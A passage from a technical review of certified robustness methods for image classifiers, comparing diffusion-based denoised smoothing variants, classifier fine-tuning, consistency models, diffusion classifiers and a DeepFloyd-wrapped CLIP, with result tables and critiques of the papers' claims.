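The cascade chooses between whole noise levels, whereas *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, by Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, fixes the total noise level σ in advance and adapts how that noise is used. The method starts from pure noise instead of a noisy copy of the image and runs the random sampler for 20 steps. Its only addition to the sampler is guidance, which moves the predicted clean image a fraction $s$ of the way towards the real input at each step. The sampler then mixes the result with the current noisy image and adds fresh noise as usual.

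The input affects the result only through the guidance, and the fresh noise partly hides that effect. This makes it possible to use differential privacy, a theory for bounding how much someone can learn about a random procedure's input from its output. If it is hard to tell from the output whether someone has changed the image slightly, the change can't have much effect on the probability of any label.

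A step's privacy level μ limits how much its output reveals about its input. A step has privacy level μ if using its output to tell two possible inputs apart is no easier than telling a draw from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ from a draw from $\mathcal{N}(\mu,1)$. Adding noise at level σ to two images a distance $r$ apart gives μ = $r/\sigma$. Over several steps, the squares of the individual μ values add up to the square of the overall μ.

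The diffusion model chooses how much noise to add to each pixel at each step, based on the current noisy image. Ordinary composition rules require these amounts to be fixed beforehand. A result called a privacy filter allows them to depend on earlier steps, provided that the total never exceeds a bound set at the start. For each pixel $i$, the bound is

$$\sum_t \left(\frac{s\,c_t}{\sigma_{t,i}}\right)^2 \le \frac{1}{\sigma^2}$$

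where $c_t$ is the weight of the predicted image in the mixture at step $t$, and $\sigma_{t,i}$ is the noise added to the pixel. When the next step would break the bound, the guidance towards the input stops. The rest of the denoising no longer uses the input, so it costs nothing.

If an attack changes pixel $i$ by $r_i$, the whole run has privacy level at most $r_i/\sigma$ for that pixel. Across all pixels, the privacy level for an attack $a$ is at most $\lVert a \rVert_2/\sigma$, the same as when noise is added once at level $\sigma$. Shpilevskiy and colleagues therefore prove that the usual radius formula holds, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are now the label probabilities at the end of the guided process.

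They tested the method on 250 ImageNet images with the public diffusion model and BEiT-Large, both unchanged. The table shows the percentage of images that got the right label with a certified radius above zero.

| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion smoothing, one call | 62.0 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| DensePure, five runs | 61.6 | 45.6 | 31.2 |
| Guided, then random denoising | 58.8 | 40.8 | 27.6 |
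| Guided, then random denoising, five runs | 60.4 | 46.8 | 32.0 |
| Guided, then one call | 61.2 | 44.8 | 31.2 |

At σ = 1.0 the guidance does not help. At the two higher levels, guidance followed by one call is 4 to 6 points better than ordinary diffusion smoothing, but no better than *DensePure* with five runs. With so few images, differences of a point or two mean little.

Shpilevskiy and colleagues explain the pattern by a trade-off between reducing noise and staying faithful to the original image. When the budget runs out, the guided image contains less noise than the noisy copy in ordinary diffusion smoothing, but some of its content comes from the diffusion model's predictions, so a blurry dog may turn into a detailed cat. At σ = 1.0, a single call already denoises most images well, so the extra detail isn't worth the risk of changing what the image shows.

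The experiment doesn't report certified accuracy at any radius above zero, so it doesn't show whether the method certifies more images at a radius of 1.0, for example. The defender still picks one σ for all images, so the trade-off between noise levels remains. The method also needs up to 20 diffusion calls per vote instead of one.

### Dual Randomized Smoothing: certify the choice itself

Sun and colleagues let the noise level vary freely between images, then certify the choice against attack. They treat the choice as a classification problem with noise levels as the classes. A small network, the variance estimator, classifies denoised copies of the image, and a vote over the results selects 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. This vote uses randomized smoothing with its own constant noise level, $\sigma_e = 1.0$, so it has a certified radius $R_\sigma$ within which the chosen level stays the same.

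The system then runs an ordinary smoothed classifier at the chosen level and computes its radius $R_c$. Inside both radii, every attacked image gets the same noise level and the same label. The final radius is therefore

$$R = \min(R_\sigma, R_c)$$

The limit that Súkeník and colleagues found doesn't apply here, because the certified ball contains no neighbours with a different noise level.

For example, if 97% of the first votes are for σ = 0.5 and 90% of the second votes are for "wolf", the two radii are 1.88 and 0.64, and the system certifies the smaller, 0.64. If only 60% of the first votes are for σ = 0.5, the first radius drops to 0.25 and the system certifies only 0.25, even if σ = 0.5 is a good choice for the input.

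Either certificate can fail by chance, so the system splits the permitted error probability of 0.001 between them. This reduces the certified radius only slightly, for example from 2.290 to 2.288 with 100,000 votes, σ = 1.0 and a 99% vote share.

To train the variance estimator, Sun and colleagues certify each training image at every candidate noise level, using 100 votes, and record the certified radii. The estimator learns to give higher probability to levels with larger radii, so choosing a level with a slightly smaller radius is penalized less than choosing one at which the image can't be certified. Another training term encourages the estimator to give the same answer for different noisy copies of an image.

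The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, with an unchanged diffusion model and classifier.

| Noise levels | Clean | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 alone | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 alone | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| 1.0 alone | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| Chosen from 0.25 and 0.5 | 78.4 | 48.4 | 25.9 | 11.6 | 0 |
| Chosen from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 68.3 | 41.3 | 19.9 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
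| Chosen from 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 | 66.4 | 35.0 | 15.7 | 7.0 | 3.0 |

σ = 0.5 alone beats the three-level version at every radius up to 1.5, although Sun and colleagues describe that version as strong at all radii. As with the cascade, the version with only the two lower levels looks more useful, because it has 5 points more clean accuracy than σ = 0.5 alone and loses at most 3 points elsewhere in the table. Adding a fourth level makes the results worse, probably because the estimator's votes split between similar levels and $R_\sigma$ shrinks.

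Fine-tuning the classifier on images denoised at the chosen levels improves results, but it changes the pretrained classifier. On CIFAR-10, this version reached 45.3% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 39.2% for multi-scale smoothing with its tuned denoiser. The paper's abstract gives this 6-point gap as a relative improvement of 15.6%. Multi-scale smoothing had higher clean accuracy, 76.5% compared with 70.5%.

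On ImageNet, with BEiT-Large and the levels 0.5 and 1.0, the results in percent were as follows.

| Method | Clean | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 alone | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 alone | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Dual smoothing, unchanged classifier | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Dual smoothing, tuned classifier | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |
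| Multi-scale smoothing, tuned denoiser | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |

Dual smoothing with a tuned classifier stays within 5 percentage points of the certified accuracy of a fixed σ = 0.5 up to radius 1.5. It also certifies 17% of images at radius 2.0, where σ = 0.5 certifies none. Multi-scale smoothing certifies more images than dual smoothing at radius 2.0 but fewer at intermediate radii. Neither method matches the best fixed noise level at every radius, so a defender who knows which radius matters is usually better off with one fixed level.

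The proof allows a different classifier at each noise level, because the level is constant within the certified ball. The variance estimator can therefore also send each image to a classifier specialized for its noise level. In a CIFAR-10 test with one classifier for σ = 0.25 and another for σ = 1.0, replacing both with stronger ones improved the combined system without any change to the method.

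Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds, 60% longer than with a single noise level. Training took about 20 hours on one graphics card for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, finding the best noise level for the training images took 128 cards about 42 hours, or about 5,400 card-hours, and training the variance estimator took another 500 card-hours.

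## Adapting the classifier to denoised images

Even at a well-chosen noise level, denoised images differ from the clean photographs in a classifier's training data. Salman and colleagues addressed this by training the denoiser to suit the classifier. Several later methods instead keep a public diffusion model and train the classifier to suit it, and two others do not use a separate denoiser and classifier. Most of these later methods certify many more images at large radii, but none works with an arbitrary, unmodified classifier.

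### What remains after denoising

Covariate shift means that a model's inputs in use have a different distribution from its training inputs, while the right answer for each input stays the same. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, by Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, traces the shift in diffusion smoothing to the diffusion model's estimate of the noise. If the noise added to the image $x$ is $\sigma\varepsilon$ and the network's estimate is $\sigma\varepsilon_\theta$, the denoised image is

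$$\hat{x} = x + \sigma\,\big(\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big)$$

with $\sigma$ on the network's pixel scale. Whatever the network gets wrong about the noise stays in the image, multiplied by the noise level. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the clean and denoised versions grew steadily with $\sigma$, both in pixel values and in LPIPS.

Hedayatnia and colleagues call this error a misestimation, but a better network could remove only part of it. Even a perfect one-shot denoiser returns an average of the possible originals, so some mismatch is unavoidable at high noise levels.

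Denoising errors can blur an image or change what it shows. A classifier can learn to recognise a blurred dog, since the label is still correct. But if a denoised dog image looks like a cat, the original label no longer fits, and training the classifier to answer "dog" may do harm. The methods below differ mainly in how they treat such images.

### Fine-tuning on denoised images

The simplest remedy is to add noise to labelled training images, denoise them, and continue training the classifier on the results with the original labels. Carlini and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with both of their classifiers. The table shows certified accuracy in percent.

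| Classifier | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, unchanged | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| ViT, unchanged | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| ViT, fine-tuned | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

Fine-tuning gains the Wide-ResNet 6 to 10 points and the ViT only 2 to 4. The Wide-ResNet is then within 3 points of the ViT at the two smaller radii and slightly ahead at the others. Most of the ViT's original lead therefore came from handling denoised images better, as the results with the deterministic sampler also suggested.

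The benefit increases with the noise. At $\sigma = 1.0$, fine-tuning raised the Wide-ResNet's certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 13.6% to 29.9%.

Carlini and colleagues write that the fine-tuned Wide-ResNet surpasses earlier smoothing methods without external data. In their comparison, this is true at radii 0.25 and 0.5, but at 0.75 and 1.0 the best earlier methods without extra data were about 3 points better.

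The certificate needs no change, because the fine-tuned classifier is fixed before any test image arrives. Hedayatnia and colleagues also give a reason why the training works. By Jensen's inequality,

$$-\log \mathbb{E}\big[F_y(\hat{x})\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log F_y(\hat{x})\big]$$

where $F_y(\hat{x})$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class $y$ for a denoised copy. The right side is the fine-tuning loss. The left side is the loss of a smoothed classifier that averages probabilities instead of counting votes. Lowering the fine-tuning loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of the smoothed classifier.

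### Training on harmful noise

Random noise rarely produces the denoised images that confuse a classifier most. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore search for noise that does, and train the classifier on the result:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{\varepsilon}\, -\log F_{\phi,y}\big(\hat{x}(\varepsilon)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the classifier's weights and $\hat{x}(\varepsilon)$ is the denoised image that results from the noise $\varepsilon$. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the method searches near a random starting point:

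1. Draw ordinary Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_0$, add it to the image, denoise and classify.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each value of the noise, following the gradient back through both the classifier and the diffusion model.
3. Move every noise value by a small step $\eta$ in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Denoise the image again with the new noise and train the classifier on the result, with the original label.

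Steps 2 and 3 can repeat, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the method uses only one round to save time. The step size is 0.1 standard deviations on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. Larger steps distort the images more and can eventually change what they show.

Changing the noise by $\sigma\Delta$ gives the same noisy copy as changing the image by $\sigma\Delta$ and keeping the noise. The method is therefore close to older adversarial training for smoothed classifiers, with a denoiser between the noisy image and the classifier. It also trains against large changes. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$, moving each of the 3,072 values by 0.1 standard deviations gives a change with an $\ell_2$ norm of about 2.8, well beyond the radii in the results.

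The table shows certified accuracy in percent for a ResNet-110 on 500 CIFAR-10 images.

| Training of the classifier | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 61.4 | 45.2 | 30.6 | 23.0 |
| Fine-tuned on randomly noised and denoised images | 69.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Fine-tuned with the search for harmful noise | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement. At radius 1.0 it adds 20 points, and the search adds another 4. The search adds the most, about 6 points, at the middle radii of 0.5 and 0.75.

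Adapting the classifier helped less on MNIST, a benchmark of small images of handwritten digits. The unchanged classifier already certified 89.0% at radius 1.25. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 89.8%, and the best version of the search raised it to 92.0%. At radius 0.5, the best method without a denoiser certified 98.2%, compared with 94.6% for the search.

### Is it a new record?

Hedayatnia and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results on all three benchmarks, and on ImageNet at every radius. But their ImageNet comparison includes only diffusion smoothing with and without fine-tuning, and they cite neither *DensePure* nor *DiffSmooth*. The table adds the BEiT-Large results for both from the original papers.

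| Method on ImageNet | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion smoothing, unchanged classifier | 62 | 54 | 40 | 30 | 13 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 22 |
| Search for harmful noise | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |
| DensePure | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |
| DiffSmooth | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 24.8 |

*DensePure* is ahead at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, so the claim of a record at every radius is wrong. At 1.5 and 3.0 the new method leads by 1 and 3 points, but its figures come from only 100 test images and have a standard error of about 5 points. The result is still impressive because the classifier has 87 million parameters, less than a third as many as BEiT-Large, and the method makes only one diffusion call per noisy copy.

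The CIFAR-10 claim, which covers radii 0.75 and 1.0, is better supported. At radius 1.0, the 46.6% is higher than the 43.6% of *DiffSmooth* and the 37.4% of *DensePure*, even though the search used a weaker classifier than *DensePure* did.

The paper also reports average certified radii, but these aren't comparable with those in other papers. Its formula counts misclassified images as zero, but the published figures apparently leave them out. On ImageNet at $\sigma = 0.5$, the reported average is 1.367. With 10,000 votes, no image can have a radius above 1.60, and the smoothed classifier was right on 79% of images, so the average over all images can't exceed 1.26.

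### Leaving out images that changed class

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) take nearly the opposite approach in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning is less effective because it includes denoised images that no longer show the original object. Their method, FT-CADIS, makes several noisy copies of each training image, denoises them, and trains only on the copies that the classifier still labels correctly.

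At the start of training, the classifier may misclassify every copy simply because denoised images are unfamiliar. In that case, the method keeps the copy with the highest score for the right class. It repeats the selection at every training step, so it can include copies that the classifier has since learned to recognise.

A second loss term trains against adversarial changes, but only for images whose denoised copies all passed the selection. These changes apply directly to the denoised image, so the gradients don't have to pass through the diffusion model, unlike in the search for harmful noise. The training target is the classifier's average prediction over the denoised copies.

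FT-CADIS updates about 1% of the classifier's parameters on ImageNet. It uses LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix and learns a correction to it in the form of a product of two much thinner matrices.

Jang and colleagues report 39.4% at radius 2.0 on ImageNet, compared with the 29.5% that Carlini and colleagues originally reported without fine-tuning. Hedayatnia and colleagues found a similar increase, from 30% to 39%, with ordinary fine-tuning alone, so the first comparison doesn't show how much the selection contributes.

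The selection also has a weakness, because it uses the classifier's own mistakes to judge which images have lost their content. If the classifier mislabels a blurry dog, the method leaves that image out, even though the classifier needs to learn from such images. The search for harmful noise has the opposite problem, because it picks the images on which the classifier does worst, and some of those may no longer show the right object. The two methods have not been compared on the same classifier and test images.

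### Denoising in representation space

The classifier needs only a representation, a vector of numbers that describes the image's content. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, by Lei, Berner and colleagues, trains one network to produce nearly the same representation for clean and noisy versions of an image, without reconstructing the clean picture.

The first stage of training uses pairs of noisy images. Both images in a pair come from the same clean image $x$ and the same noise $\varepsilon$, but at slightly different noise levels, $t$ and $t'$. The network $g$ should give them similar vectors and give other images in the batch different ones:

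$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(g(x+t\varepsilon),\, g(x+t'\varepsilon))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(g(x+t\varepsilon),\, g(x_j+t'\varepsilon_j))/\tau\big)}$$

The sum runs over all images $x_j$ in the batch, including $x$ itself. The expression has the same form as CLIP's softmax over text prompts, with images in place of the texts. Each noise level only has to match the next lower one, and this chain of matches ends at the clean image. A second loss compares differently cropped and recoloured versions of clean images. Without it, the network tended to learn trivial representations.

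The second stage adds a final layer for the class labels and fine-tunes the whole network on noisy images, separately for each $\sigma$. The method takes its noise schedule and the idea of connected noise levels from diffusion models, but doesn't use a pretrained diffusion model. It effectively produces a classifier trained on noisy images, but one that is much better prepared than the networks of 2019.

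Lei and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images and reran diffusion smoothing with a classifier about the same size as their smaller model. The table gives the time per image on one graphics card and the certified accuracy in percent.

| Method | Noisy copies | Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion smoothing | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s | 61.0 | 41.4 | 28.0 | 21.2 |
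| Consistency model, 90 million parameters | 10,000 | 6 s | 62.6 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 27.0 |
| Consistency model, 177 million parameters | 100,000 | 1 min 41 s | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 |

The smaller model is more accurate than diffusion smoothing at every radius and about 39 times faster. The paper's headline figure, an average saving of 85 times, also includes comparisons with slower methods such as *DensePure*. The larger model took longer mainly because it used ten times as many copies. Reducing the copies from 100,000 to 10,000 lowered the smaller model's accuracy by at most one point, so the larger model would probably also do well with fewer.

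The comparison is fair for classifiers of equal size, but a defender can choose a stronger public classifier. The original BEiT-Large system of Carlini and colleagues is 7 points better than the larger consistency model at radius 0.5 and 3 points better at 1.0, but 2 to 3 points worse at radii 1.5 and 2.0.

On CIFAR-10, the consistency model reached a certified accuracy of 73.4% at radius 0.25, 61.4% at 0.5, 48.0% at 0.75 and 39.2% at 1.0. The paper reports that this beats diffusion-based methods at all radii, but its figures for diffusion smoothing match those for a classifier trained on noisy images, which is poorly suited to denoised ones. The unchanged ViT used by Carlini and colleagues does better at radii 0.25 and 0.5, helped by extra training data. The time saving was also smaller, at 16 seconds per image instead of 52.

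The faster certification requires a long training run. On ImageNet, the first stage takes 600,000 steps of 4,096 images each, or about 1,900 passes through the training set. Fine-tuning adds 150 passes for each noise level. This training is worthwhile for a defender who will certify many images with the same model.

### The diffusion model as the classifier

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, remove the separate classifier and use only a class-conditional diffusion model, which receives a class label $y$ along with the noisy image. Such a model should denoise a picture of a dog more accurately with the label "dog" than with "ship".

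Bayes' rule turns this into a classifier. If all classes are equally common beforehand, the probability of class $y$ given the image is $p(x \mid y) / \sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')$. A diffusion model can't easily compute $p(x \mid y)$, but its training rests on a lower bound for the logarithm, known as the evidence lower bound:

$$\log p(x \mid y) \;\ge\; C - \sum_t w_t\, \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon \big\lVert h(x+\sigma_t\varepsilon,\, \sigma_t,\, y) - x \big\rVert_2^2$$

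Here $h$ is the model's estimate of the clean image, $w_t$ is the weight of each noise level, and $C$ is a constant. The classifier uses the bound in place of the true value, so it predicts the class with the smallest weighted denoising error. The bound may be looser for some classes than for others, which can cause wrong predictions but doesn't invalidate a smoothing certificate.

This classifier already averages over noise, and Chen and colleagues prove that its output probabilities can change only slowly as the image changes. This gives a certificate without the usual vote, but a weak one, since the radius can't exceed 0.39 and averaged 0.156 in their test.

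Larger radii require randomized smoothing, and then the base classifier has to classify noisy copies. The bound above applies to clean images, so Chen and colleagues derive another for images that already contain noise at level $\sigma_\tau$. Their better version, the approximated posterior noised diffusion classifier, handles each noisy copy $x_\tau$ as follows:

1. Denoise the copy once without a class label, giving $\hat{x}$.
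2. Add more noise to the copy to reach a range of higher noise levels.
3. For each class, denoise these noisier images with that class label and measure the squared distance from $\hat{x}$.
4. Vote for the class with the smallest weighted sum of distances.

The diffusion model was trained on noisy images at all these levels, so no classifier has to process unfamiliar denoised images. Denoising the copy and giving the result to the original diffusion classifier worked less well, certifying 68.8% of CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, compared with 82.2% for the new version. A version based on the exact bound did worse at large radii, partly because the weights from the theory were poor. At $\sigma = 0.25$, those weights gave 67.5% accuracy, and dropping the terms for lower noise levels raised it to 82.8%.

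On 512 CIFAR-10 images, the best version also certified 70.7% at radius 0.5, 54.5% at 0.75 and 38.2% at 1.0, using only 10,000 copies per image and no extra training data. Its result at radius 0.5 is 5 points higher than the fine-tuned ViT's, but at radius 1.0 the search for harmful noise certified 46.6%, which is 8.4 points higher.

The drawback is that certifying one image takes about 100 million network calls with 10,000 copies, 10 classes and 1,000 noise levels. (The paper gives a billion, which doesn't match its own formula and sample size.) This would take about 34 hours at 825 images per second, the speed Carlini and colleagues measured for their CIFAR-10 system. Using 100 noise levels cuts the computation by a factor of ten but lowers certified accuracy by 1.5 to 4 points.

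Chen and colleagues found that much of this work is needed to average out random variation, because some noisy images are hard to denoise whatever the label. Using the same noisy images for every class cancels most of that variation, and 8 noise levels were then enough to maintain accuracy in their test. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they also discard unlikely classes early.

On ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the method certified 38.3% at radius 0.5 and 32.8% at radius 1.0 with only 1,000 copies per image. *DensePure*, with a small classifier and no extra data, certified 29.3% and 18.6%. These results provide little evidence about full-size photographs, where diffusion smoothing can use much stronger classifiers.

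### What the defender has to provide

Salman and colleagues promised provable robustness without retraining or fine-tuning the classifier, and diffusion smoothing kept that promise. The later methods ask for more.

| Method | Access to the classifier's weights | Labelled images | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion smoothing | No | No | None |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Classifier |
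| Search for harmful noise | Yes | Yes | Classifier, with gradients through the diffusion model |
| FT-CADIS | Yes | Yes | About 1% of the classifier's parameters |
| Representation consistency model | No existing classifier | Yes | A new model, fine-tuned for each noise level |
| Noised diffusion classifier | No existing classifier | Only to train the diffusion model | None, given a suitable diffusion model |

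Fine-tuning takes little extra work for someone who owns the classifier. Carlini and colleagues describe the compute it needs as negligible compared with training the two original models. The classifier's own predictions on clean images could probably replace human labels, as they do in the stability objective for training denoisers. If the classifier is an online service, only the provider could fine-tune it.

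The last two methods need no access to an existing classifier because they replace it, so they don't help a defender who wants to protect a particular model. The noised diffusion classifier also requires a diffusion model trained on the right classes, and adding a class means retraining that model.

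## Wrapping CLIP with a text-to-image diffusion model

The noised diffusion classifier works only for the classes in its training data, whereas CLIP accepts any list of class names. A denoiser for CLIP must therefore handle images as varied as plates of food, car models and satellite photographs, but a diffusion model trained on ImageNet has learned only what ImageNet's photographs look like. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a model that generates images from written descriptions and was trained on a much wider range of subjects.

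### Why the denoiser works on pixels

Their denoiser is part of DeepFloyd IF, which Stability AI describes as a cascaded pixel diffusion model. It is cascaded because one network generates a 64 × 64 pixel image and a second enlarges it to 256 × 256. Many other text-to-image models, such as Stable Diffusion, compress the image into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent representation, and remove noise only from that list.

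Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the pixels, but a latent diffusion model is trained to remove Gaussian noise from the latent representation. Compressing a noisy photograph does not produce that kind of noise. Choi and colleagues call such models incompatible with denoised smoothing. The certificate would still be valid, but the model would probably remove the noise poorly.

Adding the noise to the latent representation instead would certify only the part of the network after the compression. A small change in the pixels might move the latent representation much further. If the encoder can stretch distances by a factor of up to $L$, a radius of $R$ in the latent space guarantees a radius of only $R/L$ in pixels. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) solves this with an encoder that never stretches distances, but this requires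 special layers, so an ordinary pretrained encoder can't be used.

### An upscaler as a denoiser

Choi and colleagues use the second network, which enlarges images. They expect it to stay closer to the original picture than the first network would, because it reconstructs an existing image rather than inventing one.

This network takes two images, each with its own timestep. One is the noisy image at full size. The other is the small image from the first network, stretched to full size and mixed with some noise. In denoised smoothing there is no small image, so the method uses the same noisy copy $z$ for both:

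$$D(z) = z - \sigma\,\varepsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z,\; t,\; \text{“ ”} \;\big|\; \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z,\; kt\big)$$

As before, $t$ is the timestep that matches the noise level, and $\sigma$ is on the network's pixel scale. The empty quotation marks stand for the text prompt, which is empty because the image's class is still unknown.

Setting the factor $k$ to 1.8 gives the network a timestep that overstates the noise in the second image. Choi and colleagues explain that the network is meant to receive a blurry, enlarged image there but gets one with too much fine detail. A later timestep makes it rely less on that detail. On ImageNet at $\sigma = 0.5$, raising $k$ from 1.0 to 1.8 increased certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 8.4% to 17.6%, and clean accuracy from 28.8% to 42.0%.

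### Adapting to a list of class names

The wrapper already works in this form, but Choi and colleagues also adapt it to each classification task, using only the names of the classes:

1. Generate one image per class with DeepFloyd IF, from a prompt such as "A photo of a {class}, a type of food."
2. Fine-tune the denoiser on these images for 500 steps.
3. Fine-tune CLIP's image and text encoders on noisy, denoised versions of the same images.

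Step 2 builds on DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a text-to-image model a new subject from a few pictures by linking them to a meaningless word, here "sks". That word then replaces the empty prompt during denoising. The training objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \text{“sks”} \mid x_t, kt)\big\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\ell_{\text{CE}}\big(F(\hat{x}),\, c\big)$$

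where $x_t$ is a generated image with noise, $\hat{x}$ is its denoised version, $c$ is the class it was meant to show and $F$ is the classifier. The first term trains the network to estimate the noise, and the second trains it to produce images that CLIP recognises. The second term closely resembles the stability objective of Salman and colleagues. Step 3 uses the second term alone, this time to update CLIP.

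As with the earlier fine-tuning methods, the certificate remains valid, but a new list of classes requires adapting the model again. Generating an image takes about two minutes on one graphics card, so the thousand images for ImageNet take about 33 hours. Fine-tuning takes less than an hour on four cards.

Choi and colleagues call the method data-free. The defender collects no images, but the diffusion model was trained on a vast number of them. The European Open Source AI Index's *DeepFloyd* entry lists part of an image-text collection called LAION-A and some internal datasets as training data, so outsiders can't check whether it overlaps with the test sets. Choi and colleagues also chose $k = 1.8$ by measuring CLIP's accuracy on a small set of real ImageNet images.

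### Results on eight datasets

The main test uses CLIP-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models, on about 500 images from each of eight datasets. It compares four systems under $\ell_2$ attacks of length 0.5 and 1.0:

- CLIP without any defence.
- CLIP with randomized smoothing but no denoiser.
- TeCoA, a 2022 method that fine-tunes CLIP on attacked ImageNet images so that they still match the right text.
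- CLIP with the adapted diffusion wrapper.

The attack, projected gradient descent, takes 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Against the wrapper, it computes the gradient through the denoiser and averages it over 32 random noise draws at each step.

The table shows average accuracy in percent. The wrapper apparently uses a noise level of 0.25 for attacks of length 0.5 and a noise level of 0.5 for attacks of length 1.0, judging by the ablation results.

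| System | Clean (0.5 version) | Attack of 0.5 | Clean (1.0 version) | Attack of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 70.3 | 4.0 | 70.3 | 1.5 |
| Smoothed, no denoiser | 51.5 | 24.7 | 34.2 | 7.4 |
| TeCoA | 65.7 | 36.8 | 62.0 | 16.1 |
| Wrapped CLIP, measured | 69.6 | 53.7 | 68.5 | 45.0 |
| Wrapped CLIP, certified | 66.1 | 44.5 | 59.8 | 31.4 |

The last row gives certified accuracy at radius 0, 0.5, 0 and 1.0. It is higher than TeCoA's accuracy under attack, both on average and on each of the eight datasets. A stronger attack with the same perturbation length could only lower TeCoA's score, and it could not break the wrapper's certificates.

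| Dataset | Undefended, clean | TeCoA, attack of 0.5 | Wrapped, attack of 0.5 | Certified, r = 0.5 | Certified, r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (objects) | 97.8 | 59.4 | 80.4 | 66.0 | 41.2 |
| Caltech (objects) | 81.9 | 56.2 | 71.3 | 65.1 | 55.8 |
| Pets | 85.7 | 51.2 | 68.6 | 60.8 | 46.5 |
| Food | 83.0 | 32.9 | 59.0 | 45.7 | 28.9 |
| Flowers | 66.3 | 33.5 | 45.2 | 34.9 | 18.9 |
| SUN (scenes) | 56.8 | 29.9 | 41.8 | 32.1 | 22.5 |
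| Cars | 52.7 | 12.5 | 33.2 | 28.4 | 18.9 |
| DTD (textures) | 37.8 | 18.8 | 29.7 | 23.0 | 18.2 |

The wrapper's lead over TeCoA in certified accuracy is largest on Cars at radius 0.5, where TeCoA's ImageNet training seems to help least. On Flowers the lead is only 1.4 points, which could be due to chance.

For the clean accuracy of 69.6%, Choi and colleagues let the unsmoothed classifier decide whenever the vote among 100 noisy copies was too close to call. They applied this rule only when measuring clean accuracy, so the 69.6% and the 53.7% describe slightly different systems. A deployed system with this rule would be easy to attack, because an attacker who forced a close vote would leave the decision to a classifier with no protection.

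The rule also explains an odd result on ImageNet. Increasing the number of votes from 25 to 400 lowered measured clean accuracy from 58.0% to 54.2% and raised accuracy under attack from 26.0% to 35.2%. With only 25 votes, the unsmoothed classifier handles many of the images, and undefended CLIP scores 58.2%. Choi and colleagues present the number of votes as a way to trade clean accuracy against robustness, but much of that trade-off probably comes from how they count abstentions. The 66.1% and 59.8% in the last row are better estimates of the certified system's clean accuracy.

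### The gap between measured and certified accuracy

At an attack length of 0.5, the wrapper classifies 53.7% of images correctly under attack but certifies only 44.5%, a gap of about 9 points. At a length of 1.0, the gap is almost 14 points.

One reason is that the certificate has to hold for the worst possible base classifier. In both versions the radius is twice the noise level, and certifying it takes about 98% of the votes. Suppose the correct label gets 90% of the votes at $\sigma = 0.25$. The certified radius is then 0.32, so the image doesn't count as certified at radius 0.5. In the worst case, an attack of length 0.5 could cut the correct label's share to 24%, although a real attack may barely lower it.

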